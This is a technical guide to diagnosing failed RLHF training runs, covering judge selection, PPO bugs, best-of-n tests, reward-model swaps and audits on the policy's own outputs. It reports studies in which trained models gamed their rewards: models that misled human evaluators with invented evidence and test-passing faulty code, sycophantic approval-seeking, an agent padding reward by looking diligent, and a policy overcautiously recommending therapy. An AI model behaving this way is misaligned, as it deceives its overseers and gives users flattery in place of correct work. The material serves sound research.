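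In this account, the A/B tests are more clearly at fault than the thumbs data, because they relied partly on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal. A policy that had learned to win quick approval at the expense of honesty could do well on both. OpenAI describes several changes made together and reports no comparison with the new signal removed, so the account does not establish that the thumbs data caused the failure. It also gives no sign that a reward model mispredicted what users would approve of.

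### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make people worse at judging a model's answers. In one task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS dataset, it wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

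The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval and false positives both rose:

| Task and training reward | Approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
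| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS are percentage-point differences, from the first and last rows.

Evaluators were not simply trying less hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the training reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

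Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the results came from a standard RLHF set-up. Their critique appeared on the forum LessWrong and in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They found that the QuALITY code gave the policy only the opening of each story and gave the reward model none of it. They used GPT-4o to check the openings, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The policy usually had too little information to find the right answer and the reward model had no story to check it against, so training could improve little except how persuasive the policy sounded.

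Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story, using a newer policy model and prompting it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They attribute the original divergence between reward and correctness entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the new prompts must account for some of the difference between the runs. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

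Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of that result.

Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version that flawed reward models were part of the design, and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to check a long text. They add that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story.

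The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect on QuALITY. It leaves intact the finding that experienced people, working carefully, accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The three-minute time limit probably contributed, since QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in that time.

### Choosing judges, instructions and time limits

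The people who define the task should judge many pairs themselves before hiring anyone else. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a small group of labellers and discussed their disagreements before drafting the instructions. New labellers practised on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For those who stayed, 10% to 20% of questions still came from a shared pool so that the team could keep measuring agreement.

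Instructions to labellers should cover the shortcuts a policy might find. A summarisation team, for instance, needs to decide how much copying is acceptable and tell its labellers. Ziegler and colleagues also recommend asking less ambiguous questions where possible. Two labellers may disagree about which of several flawed summaries is best, but readily agree that a problem one of them has found is real. Asking them to describe the problems could therefore give more consistent results.

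At least some judges in the final evaluation should come from outside the pool that labelled the training data. Language models are not a safe substitute for these judges. In Yan and colleagues' evaluation, human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a system of several AI annotators.

To check whether a time limit affects the judgements, the team can have people judge a sample again without one. The sample should include outputs from both the starting model and the policy, because RLHF may have made only the policy's mistakes harder to spot. Suppose both models are right half the time, and judges accept every correct answer. If they also accept 30% of the starting model's wrong answers and 50% of the policy's, approval will rise from 65% to 75% even though correctness has not improved.

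Unease among expert testers is worth investigating even when the metrics look good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns of this kind. A useful first step is to turn the unease into a test, such as a set of prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and wants agreement.

Noisy labels can still be worth keeping for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate, and that including even low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out. Each verdict matters more in the evaluation set, so it makes sense to collect several judgements per pair there.

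### When people really do disagree

Some disagreements reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from something one of them had missed, though people also give way in discussions. Discussion is less likely to settle whether answers should be brief or detailed, because people want different things.

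Showing judges some of the same pairs again a few weeks later helps to distinguish guessing from differences in taste. People who were guessing will often contradict themselves, while people with different tastes will mostly repeat their choices. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks that need only one round of judgements, provided the same people judge every item. In the study, panels of five professional designers ranked images from four models. The researchers measured how closely the rankings matched and how large the majorities were, and checked whether majority preferences went in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent such a circle.

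The designers agreed more than chance would predict on all nine criteria, but only moderately. Typography and spatial accuracy produced about twice as much signal as colour harmony. A small model trained on the rankings reached 61.1% accuracy, against a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%. It had covered a little under half the distance from chance to that ceiling, but only about a fifth of the distance from chance to 100%.

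If judges fall into groups with different tastes, the team should report a win rate for each group. A policy that wins 80% of comparisons with one group and 30% with another of equal size averages 55%, which describes neither group. Collecting more labels from the same mixture won't resolve this, because the reward model would still give each response one score for everybody. The team has to decide whose preferences the policy should serve, or train it to adapt to different users. Stiennon and colleagues argue that researchers' own labels are probably not the right gold standard for tasks like these, and that developers should hire people from the groups the technology affects to help define good behaviour and label the data.

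## Ruling out the optimiser, the code and the prompts

Even with judges the team trusts, a failed run may come from the optimiser, the code or the prompts instead of the reward model. Reading the training logs takes almost no effort. Having people judge the reward model's picks from the starting model's samples takes a few hundred comparisons, and training again with a different reward model takes at least one more full run. The logs and the human comparisons should come first, since they may make retraining unnecessary.

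### Did the reward rise at all?

If the average reward model score hasn't risen on a fixed set of prompts, the policy has not learned to exploit the reward model. The most likely causes are the PPO settings or a bug, although a reward model that gives every response to a prompt nearly the same score also produces a flat curve. A short run with a trivial reward, such as one point for any answer under 50 words, can help distinguish these cases. If PPO can't raise that reward either, something other than the reward model is preventing it from learning.

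Many PPO bugs leave the program running normally. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation system from scratch and listed more than 20 details that matter. One concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO makes several updates on each batch of responses. For every token (a word or part of a word), it divides the probability the policy gives the token now by the probability it gave when it wrote the token. Before the first update, that ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability on each pass, so the ratios start out wrong and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

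Other bugs involve the special token that marks the end of a response. The reward model produces a number at every token, but its training only adjusts the one at the end. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the number is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end token, and only the 0.65 is meaningful. Code that reads the wrong position therefore trains the policy on meaningless numbers. A response that never ends has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1.

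Many programs also use the end token as padding to fill out short responses in a batch. Supervised training then ignores the real end tokens along with the padding, so the starting model never learns to stop. The resulting long outputs can be mistaken for the effect of a reward model that favours length.

Correct code doesn't guarantee a good run. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. However, two of their four one-billion-parameter runs drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model. Those two earned a higher reward, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of those summaries ran sentences together without spaces.

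The small reward models probably contributed to the failures, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. But each random seed had its own starting model, reward model and policy, so the results don't show which of these made the two runs go wrong.

### What to watch besides the reward

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO. The training loss settled and the reward climbed, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better. Three other measurements changed markedly: KL divergence rose, responses grew longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the responses are under the policy's own probabilities, so a fall suggests they had become formulaic. Zheng and colleagues recommend plotting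 these three measurements because they are better indicators of a run's stability than the reward or the loss.

They then tried many ways of restraining PPO. Limiting each normalised reward to within 0.3 standard deviations of the average kept a run stable for a while, but the warning measurements still rose slowly. A KL penalty on every token, with a coefficient of 0.05, gave lasting stability. Bai and colleagues had used 0.001 and seen little effect. The final recipe, PPO-max, combines this penalty with several other restraints and stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmlessness, people preferred its policy 62% of the time and the starting model 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

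A stronger penalty also keeps the policy away from text that the reward model misjudges, so it could help whether PPO or the reward model was at fault. Zheng and colleagues' reward models did have faults. Where their Chinese model's scores differed most from the labellers' preferences, it had given the higher score to a much longer response, often one with invented facts. Responses also grew longer early in training under every variant they tried, which they think may reflect a bias in the reward model.

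Using separate programs to generate responses and compute updates is a more recent source of trouble. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs load the same weights but differ in numerical precision and in the order in which they add numbers, so they give the same token different probabilities. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their components, because a tiny difference can change which components are used.

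*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that this mismatch can wreck a run by itself. The experiment compared vLLM, a common generation program, with one built to match the training program exactly, and kept everything else the same. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model then learned to solve maths problems:

| Generation program | Training reward | Held-out reward |
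|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| Exact match | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Maths answers can be checked directly, so a learned reward model could not have caused the failure. The training reward also fell, whereas it normally keeps rising when a policy exploits a reward model.

KL estimates can miss the start of such a collapse. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the KL between successive policies barely changed for 700 steps, while the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40. A more direct check is to compute the probability of the same tokens in both programs and look at the largest differences as well as the average. In one run the average difference was small, but the two programs' probabilities for some tokens differed by a factor of nearly 2.7.

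*Beyond Precision* (2026) recommends treating a surge in response length as an early warning of this kind of instability. But length also surges when a reward model scores long answers too highly. Instability is the better explanation if the reward then falls, while the reward model is the likelier cause if the reward keeps rising.

### Testing the reward model with best-of-n

When the reward score has risen but people are still unimpressed, the reward model may be scoring bad responses highly, or PPO may be damaging the policy while optimising for good ones. Best-of-n sampling can help to tell these apart because it doesn't use PPO.

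For each of a few hundred prompts, the team draws 17 responses from the starting model. The reward model scores 16 of them, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one. Judges then compare this winner with the seventeenth response, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the winners, the reward model is at fault, since the test involves no reinforcement learning. If they prefer the winners but don't prefer the PPO policy to the starting model, the more likely cause is the optimiser or too much optimisation.

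A disappointing result counts against the reward model only if the 16 responses differ in quality. To check this, a skilled person can pick the best of the 16 on a sample of prompts. If judges can't tell those picks from random responses either, the reward model had no better responses to select.

The team should also compare the result with the win rate that the score gaps predict. If the scores of responses to the same prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the winners will beat random responses about 81% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it predicts 63%.

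Best-of-n moves the output distribution a known distance from the starting model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking every response the starting model might give to a prompt by score, with u as a response's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to fall at any position. The best of n responses falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes a response at that position n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

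The KL is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 3.2 nats for n = 64. It grows so slowly with n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The formula assumes that no two samples are the same. If the starting model gives the same short answer 16 times, choosing among them changes nothing and the true KL is zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for how likely the winning response was under the starting model.

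Passing at n = 16 is a mild test for a reward model, because it only has to rank responses that the starting model writes fairly often. Suppose the starting model writes a bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. Best-of-16 would produce that response on about one prompt in 625, so the judges would probably never notice. Under the ideal-optimiser formula with β at 0.1, the policy would write it about 69% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies had moved much further from the starting model than best-of-16 can. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports reward models that did well in best-of-n but lagged in PPO.

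*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, compared two ways of using the same reward model. People preferred the answer it scored highest out of 64 to the supervised model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained against it with reinforcement learning to that same baseline only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

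The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may have needed more tuning. It also notes that most of the reward model's training data came from supervised and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning. If the second explanation is right, the reward model was partly at fault, even though it had passed the best-of-n test.

To help decide between these explanations, the team can find the PPO checkpoint whose average proxy reward matches that of the best-of-16 winners, and have people compare the two sets of responses. Gao and colleagues confirmed in simulations what the judgements of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had suggested, that PPO and best-of-n are better compared at the same proxy reward than at the same KL.

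If the PPO and best-of-n responses are about equally good at the same score, PPO was working properly at that point, and any later decline suggests too much optimisation against a flawed reward model. If the PPO responses are much worse, the optimiser and the code are worth checking. A small shortfall is normal, because in Gao and colleagues' simulations reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n.

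The same human comparisons can expose unsuitable prompts. If the winners beat random responses on ordinary questions but not on prompts with many constraints, the reward model probably can't tell whether a response meets those constraints, as Rufus-Air's developers found. Reading the exact text that each model receives can also reveal faults. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reward model never received the story, and tuning could not have fixed that.

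### Changing only the reward model

The most direct test is to repeat the run with a different reward model and keep everything else fixed, including the starting model, the prompts and the PPO settings. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Elephant in the Room* with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each.

Liu and colleagues began by cleaning HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs that Bai and colleagues had released. GPT-4 judged each pair four times. Liu and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least three verdicts agreed, unless the preferred response was toxic or the responses were identical or empty. GPT-4 had reversed the original label on 29% of the roughly 72,700 training pairs they kept.

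They then used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, once with each reward model. Three postgraduates compared the resulting policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the mixed test set | Human verdicts on the policy: win / tie / loss | Starling-34B's average score for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51 / 24 / 25 | −8.5 |
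| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58 / 20 / 22 | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80 / 12 / 8 | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80 / 18 / 2 | −7.5 |

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The gap between 51% and 80% wins is large enough to matter, and only the reward model differed. During training, the worst policy (Beaver's) had the highest average reward and the best (Starling's) had the lowest. Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models caused this, but it could also be because each reward model has an arbitrary zero point.

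They also tested whether a reward model could replace human evaluators. The annotators scored responses from PPO-trained versions of Alpaca-7B, and their scores agreed reasonably well with Starling-34B's but poorly with those of a reward model based on GPT-J. The comparison used averages over five portions of each test set, so it is weak evidence of how well either model scored individual responses.

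Some of this evidence is circular. GPT-4 supplied the labels that define accuracy and also judged the finished policies. Starling-34B, which graded the policies, belongs to the same family as Starling-7B, so it could share that model's biases and favour the policy trained with Starling-7B. The human judgments avoid this problem. They clearly separate the top two policies from the bottom two, but the top two have the same share of wins and differ only in ties and losses.

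The ranking also changes between test sets. On helpfulness prompts, Starling-34B scored the Pythia-trained policy higher (−7.2) than the Starling-trained one (−7.5), although Starling-7B was the more accurate reward model on those prompts by eight points. The Starling-trained policy's overall lead came from the harmlessness prompts.

The human comparison used the dataset's responses as its baseline, rather than Alpaca-7B's responses before training. Beaver-7B's accuracy was below chance, yet people preferred the responses of the policy trained with it twice as often as the dataset's. Alpaca-7B's responses may already have been better than the dataset's before training. The experiment shows that the choice of reward model affected the outcome, but not whether any of the four runs made Alpaca-7B worse.

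*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* does compare the trained policies with the starting model. It used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and changed only the reward. GPT-4 gave the 3-billion-parameter starting model an average of 3.59 out of 5. Policies trained on two learned reward models scored 3.99 and 3.98. Policies trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L, two formulas that measure similarity to a reference answer, scored 3.49 and 3.37, below the starting model. The same optimiser and prompts produced clear gains with the learned reward models, so the two formulas are the obvious cause of the failures.

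A swap test is more convincing if both reward models' scores have the same spread on the starting model's responses. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so if the spreads differ, one reward model might seem better only because it pushed the policy less hard.

The team should also repeat the original run with a new random seed. Two of Huang and colleagues' four small runs failed by chance. If half of all runs fail this way, a second run has an even chance of succeeding with either reward model, so one success with a new reward model would be weak evidence that the old one was at fault.

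The reverse experiment keeps the reward and changes the optimiser. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, compared PPO with three algorithms that don't train a separate model to predict future reward. PPO scored about 0.09 points lower than they did and took about 30% longer. A gap like that would point to the optimiser, because all four used the same reward. The study also measured how much the training judge overestimated progress. One GRPO policy gained 0.265 points according to that judge, but only 0.111 according to an independent one.

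If a run still fails with a reward model that has worked well in the same code before, the original reward model is probably not the cause. Failure with an untested replacement is weaker evidence, because both reward models may share a fault.

### A collapse first blamed on truncation

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure whose first explanation was misleading. The policy was an agent that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward was a hand-built sum of five parts: one for a correct answer, one for using the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

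At step 1302, responses grew so long that they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Truncation looked like the cause, so Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416.

By step 1000, the training score had already risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Four of the five parts affected the reward whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could gain by looking diligent while getting more answers wrong. Verma changed the formula so that these four parts counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, and reports that the exploitation stopped. The fault was in the reward's design, and the run used no learned reward model.

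Limits do sometimes cause failures, though. The same agent did badly on questions that needed several searches, because it ran out of turns. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. In both cases, changing the limit quickly showed whether it mattered.

### Symptoms, causes and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The score stays flat from the start | PPO settings, a bug, or a reward model that barely separates responses | Train briefly on a trivial reward, and check how much scores vary within each prompt |
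| The training reward rises, then falls sharply | Unstable optimisation, or a mismatch between the generation and training programs | Compare the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens |
| Responses run on without ending | A mishandled end token, or a reward model that favours length | Inspect the raw tokens, and check whether the starting model also fails to stop |
| The score rises, the win rate doesn't, and best-of-16 winners are no better than random responses | The reward model or its labels | Check that judges prefer a skilled person's picks from the same samples |
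| The score rises, the win rate doesn't, but best-of-16 winners are better | Too much optimisation, or a fault in PPO | Have people judge the PPO checkpoint whose score matches the winners' |
| Quality falls on one kind of prompt only | Prompts the reward model can't score, or missing text | Split the best-of-16 results by kind of prompt, and read the exact inputs |
| Responses hit the length limit as the run collapses | The limit itself, or a reward that the policy is exploiting | Raise the limit, and look for an earlier fall in held-out quality |
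| The run fails again with a reward model that has worked in the same code | The optimiser's settings, the prompts or the starting model | Keep the reward model and change the optimiser |
| The run fails on several seeds, but succeeds on several with another reward model | The original reward model | Match the spread of the two models' scores and repeat the swap |

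## Testing the reward model on the policy's own outputs

Best-of-n and swap tests can show that the reward model is at fault, but not which responses it scores wrongly. To find those, the team has people compare pairs of responses that the policy wrote, then checks how often the reward model prefers the same response they do.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss the fault

Teams usually measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs held back from its training data. Those pairs come from the same models as the training pairs, so a good result shows only that the reward model can rank that kind of response. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts during RLHF. If those responses differ a lot from the ones in the test pairs, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

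The mismatch can exist from the first training step if the labelled responses came from other models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares generative reward models trained on outputs from the policy, from a weaker model and from a stronger one. All improved on validation data that resembled their own training data, but those trained on other models' outputs did not improve performance on the final task, possibly because they generalised poorly.

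A mismatch can also develop later, as training moves the policy away from the responses that people labelled. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) why even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would not prevent this. A reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training it produces the approximation with the lowest average loss on those responses. Large errors on responses that the starting model rarely writes barely affect that average. Once the policy writes those responses often, a different approximation would fit better.

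Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task and a very small reward model. The reward model ranked the initial policy's samples accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined.

Much larger reward models can also score unfamiliar text wrongly. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested Google. The other was a confident explanation containing errors, and the reward models scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained only model-written responses, although labellers who liked confident answers could have caused the same error.

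### Running the audit

The team draws about 400 prompts from the training distribution and picks an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, plus the starting model. Each model writes two responses to every prompt, with the same sampling settings as in training. Judges choose the better response in each pair, working blind and from one shuffled batch as before. The team then calculates the reward model's accuracy separately for each checkpoint.

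Pairs from a single checkpoint don't reveal scoring errors that affect all its responses equally. If every late response flatters the user to the same degree, the reward model could rank these responses well against each other while scoring them all too highly. Comparing late responses with the starting model's responses to the same prompts would expose this, and the team may already have labels for these comparisons from measuring the win rate.

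With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The team should also calculate accuracy for each type of task, because a good average can hide a task on which the scores are useless. But if the 400 pairs are split equally among ten task types, the margin for each type is about 15 points. Only large differences between tasks would be detectable, so any task that looks bad needs more labels.

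Several people should judge some of the pairs from each checkpoint, so that the team can tell whether human agreement changes as well.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that a fault exists, but not when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that dated faults by surveying many checkpoints to find the interval where the change occurred, then narrowing it. Human audits can work the same way. If the reward model's accuracy is good at step 400 but no better than chance by step 800, the team should label pairs from step 600 next. The agent's three successes mostly involved visible shortcuts, such as repeated words or templates, so subtler faults may be harder to date.

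### Comparing predicted and observed preferences

Accuracy ignores the size of the score gap, so the team should also check calibration on each checkpoint's pairs. To do this, they compare how often people prefer the higher-scoring response with the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for that gap, as Bai and colleagues did on held-out pairs.

In this invented example, half of the pairs from each source have a score gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 2. The formula predicts an accuracy of 62% at the smaller gap and 88% at the larger one, or 75% overall.

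| Source of the pairs | Accuracy at a gap of 0.5 | Accuracy at a gap of 2 | Overall accuracy | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original held-out pairs | 62% | 88% | 75% | 74% |
| Starting model | 61% | 83% | 72% | 73% |
| Early checkpoint | 59% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle checkpoint | 55% | 63% | 59% | 72% |
| Late checkpoint | 51% | 49% | 50% | 72% |

The problem does not show up on the original pairs. By the late checkpoint, a gap of 2 does not predict which response people prefer, but PPO still uses it as a strong signal. The judges still agree with each other about as often as before, so the responses differ in ways that people can see. If their agreement had also fallen to about 50%, the responses might have been equally good.

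A smaller fall in accuracy is weaker evidence that the reward model is at fault. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs of responses from their early models, 70% on pairs from models that used best-of-n, and 67% on pairs from RLHF policies. Its training data included all three kinds of response, so unfamiliarity with the RLHF policies' responses is not an obvious explanation. Bai and colleagues point out that high-quality responses are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in score.

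Comparing the reward model's accuracy with the size of its reward gaps shows whether it is calibrated. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 67% for a gap of 0.7, so a reward model with that accuracy would be calibrated if its gaps were that small, but badly overconfident if they were 2.

Before paying for any labels, the team can also check whether the policy's scores fall within the range of scores in the preference data. Calibration on the original pairs can't be used to judge scores outside that range. Bai and colleagues found that an earlier policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, while its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail. They linked this kind of imbalance to policies that overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

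A reward model can stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the reward was a judge model's probability that an answer was correct. An answer key made it possible to check all 25,600 of the policy's samples. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so on average the policy never gained by exploiting the judge's errors. Open-ended responses have no answer key, so the same check requires people to grade them.

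### A reward model trained on other models' responses

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, describe a case from the Moscow company SaluteDevices in which the reward model's training data did not match the policy's outputs even before RLHF began. They first trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. On pairs of responses from their own model, it agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time.

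They then collected their own preference data, with separate quality criteria for ten types of task, but the responses still came from other models. The better response was also the longer one in about 70% of these pairs. To stop the reward model from relying on length, they balanced the training data so that the better response was longer in only half of the pairs.

The results looked reasonable on test pairs from the same dataset. Even when the better response was shorter, accuracy was above 50% on nine of the ten tasks. But on pairs written by the starting model, it fell below 50% on seven tasks when the better response was shorter:

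| Task | Dataset pairs, better response shorter | Starting model's pairs, better response shorter | Starting model's pairs, better response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 57.7% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| Chat | 69.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% |
| Closed question answering | 82.4% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Text generation | 78.0% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Open question answering | 68.8% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Summarisation | 59.4% | 33.7% | 71.7% |
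| Rewriting | 48.4% | 45.5% | 71.4% |
| Translation | 78.1% | 36.5% | 72.2% |
| Classification | 56.3% | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| Extraction | 74.4% | 36.4% | 74.6% |

Kutalev and Markoff conclude that the reward model learned no useful criteria other than length. Its results on the dataset pairs suggest that it did learn some, but that they transferred poorly to the starting model's responses. Two responses from one model may also differ less in quality than two from different models, in which case length would determine more of the rankings.

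Averaged equally over the ten tasks, the new reward model's accuracy on the starting model's pairs was 66% when the better response was longer and 46% when it was shorter. Overall accuracy would be 56% if the two cases were equally common, or about 60% if the better response were longer in 70% of pairs, as in the original data. Either way, the new reward model was not much better than the first. Kutalev and Markoff do not report the number of pairs behind each figure, so results such as 45% could be chance. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 10 points.

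In one experiment, a policy was trained with PPO against a reward model of this kind. The average score rose steadily and ended well above the starting model's on the same prompts. Responses grew longer at first, but later gains in score came from other changes. In side-by-side comparisons with the starting model, the policy was better at some types of task and worse at others.

Kutalev and Markoff say this "could be" because the reward model scored the worsened tasks less effectively. They chart the results by task, but they don't name the worsened tasks in the text or compare them with the accuracy figures, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, and the two length cases are weighted equally, the tasks most likely to worsen are open question answering, brainstorming and summarisation, where the reward model's accuracy on the starting model's pairs was about 52% or 53%. Text generation,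 at about 64%, should have done best. With only ten tasks, the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement would need to be at least about 0.65 to be clearly more than chance.

The accuracy figures also come from the starting model's responses, not from PPO checkpoints, so they show that the reward model was unreliable when training began but not whether it became less reliable during training.

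The optimiser may also have contributed. Kutalev and Markoff kept PPO stable by rescaling its updates to roughly the same size throughout training. When the reward stopped rising, the updates became chaotic instead of shrinking, and the policy gradually deteriorated. They limited the deterioration by stopping when benchmark scores began to fall, but a maths or coding benchmark could easily miss a decline in chat or summarisation.

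### Collecting fresh comparisons

The obvious remedy is to label pairs of the policy's own responses and train on those. Kutalev and Markoff tested the idea with DPO. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on three preference datasets and compared each result with the starting model:

| Preference data | Pairs | Passes over the data | Learning rate | Wins for DPO vs starting model | Tasks that got worse |
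|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses | about 200,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 57 to 43 | Some |
| Pairs filtered by perplexity | about 380,000 | 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 64 to 36 | 2 of 10, slightly |
| Starting model's own responses | about 11,000 | 6 | 10⁻⁷ | 64 to 36 | None |

The filter selected existing pairs of responses that the starting model could plausibly have written. For each type of task, the team calculated the perplexity of the starting model's own responses and set a limit that 95% of them fell below. The team then kept a pair from its own data or Nectar, a large public dataset, only if both responses had a perplexity below that limit.

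For the last dataset, the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the team chose the two that differed most. Three assessors judged each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. The resulting 11,000 pairs gave the same overall result as a dataset 35 times as large, without worsening performance on any task.

This supports the view that mismatched data caused much of the trouble. But the runs also differed in the amount of data, the number of passes and the learning rate, and the smallest dataset had the cleanest labels. The results also don't isolate the reward model's effect, because DPO removes both the reward model and PPO. To isolate it, Kutalev and Markoff would have had to train a new reward model on the 11,000 pairs and repeat the PPO run with everything else unchanged.

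An experiment by Bai and colleagues comes much closer. They trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only comparisons from their early models and the other using an even mixture of comparisons from the early models, best-of-n policies and RLHF policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model under the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. Because the datasets were the same size, extra data can't explain the difference. However, the training prompts differed somewhat, since each run drew some of them from its own comparisons.

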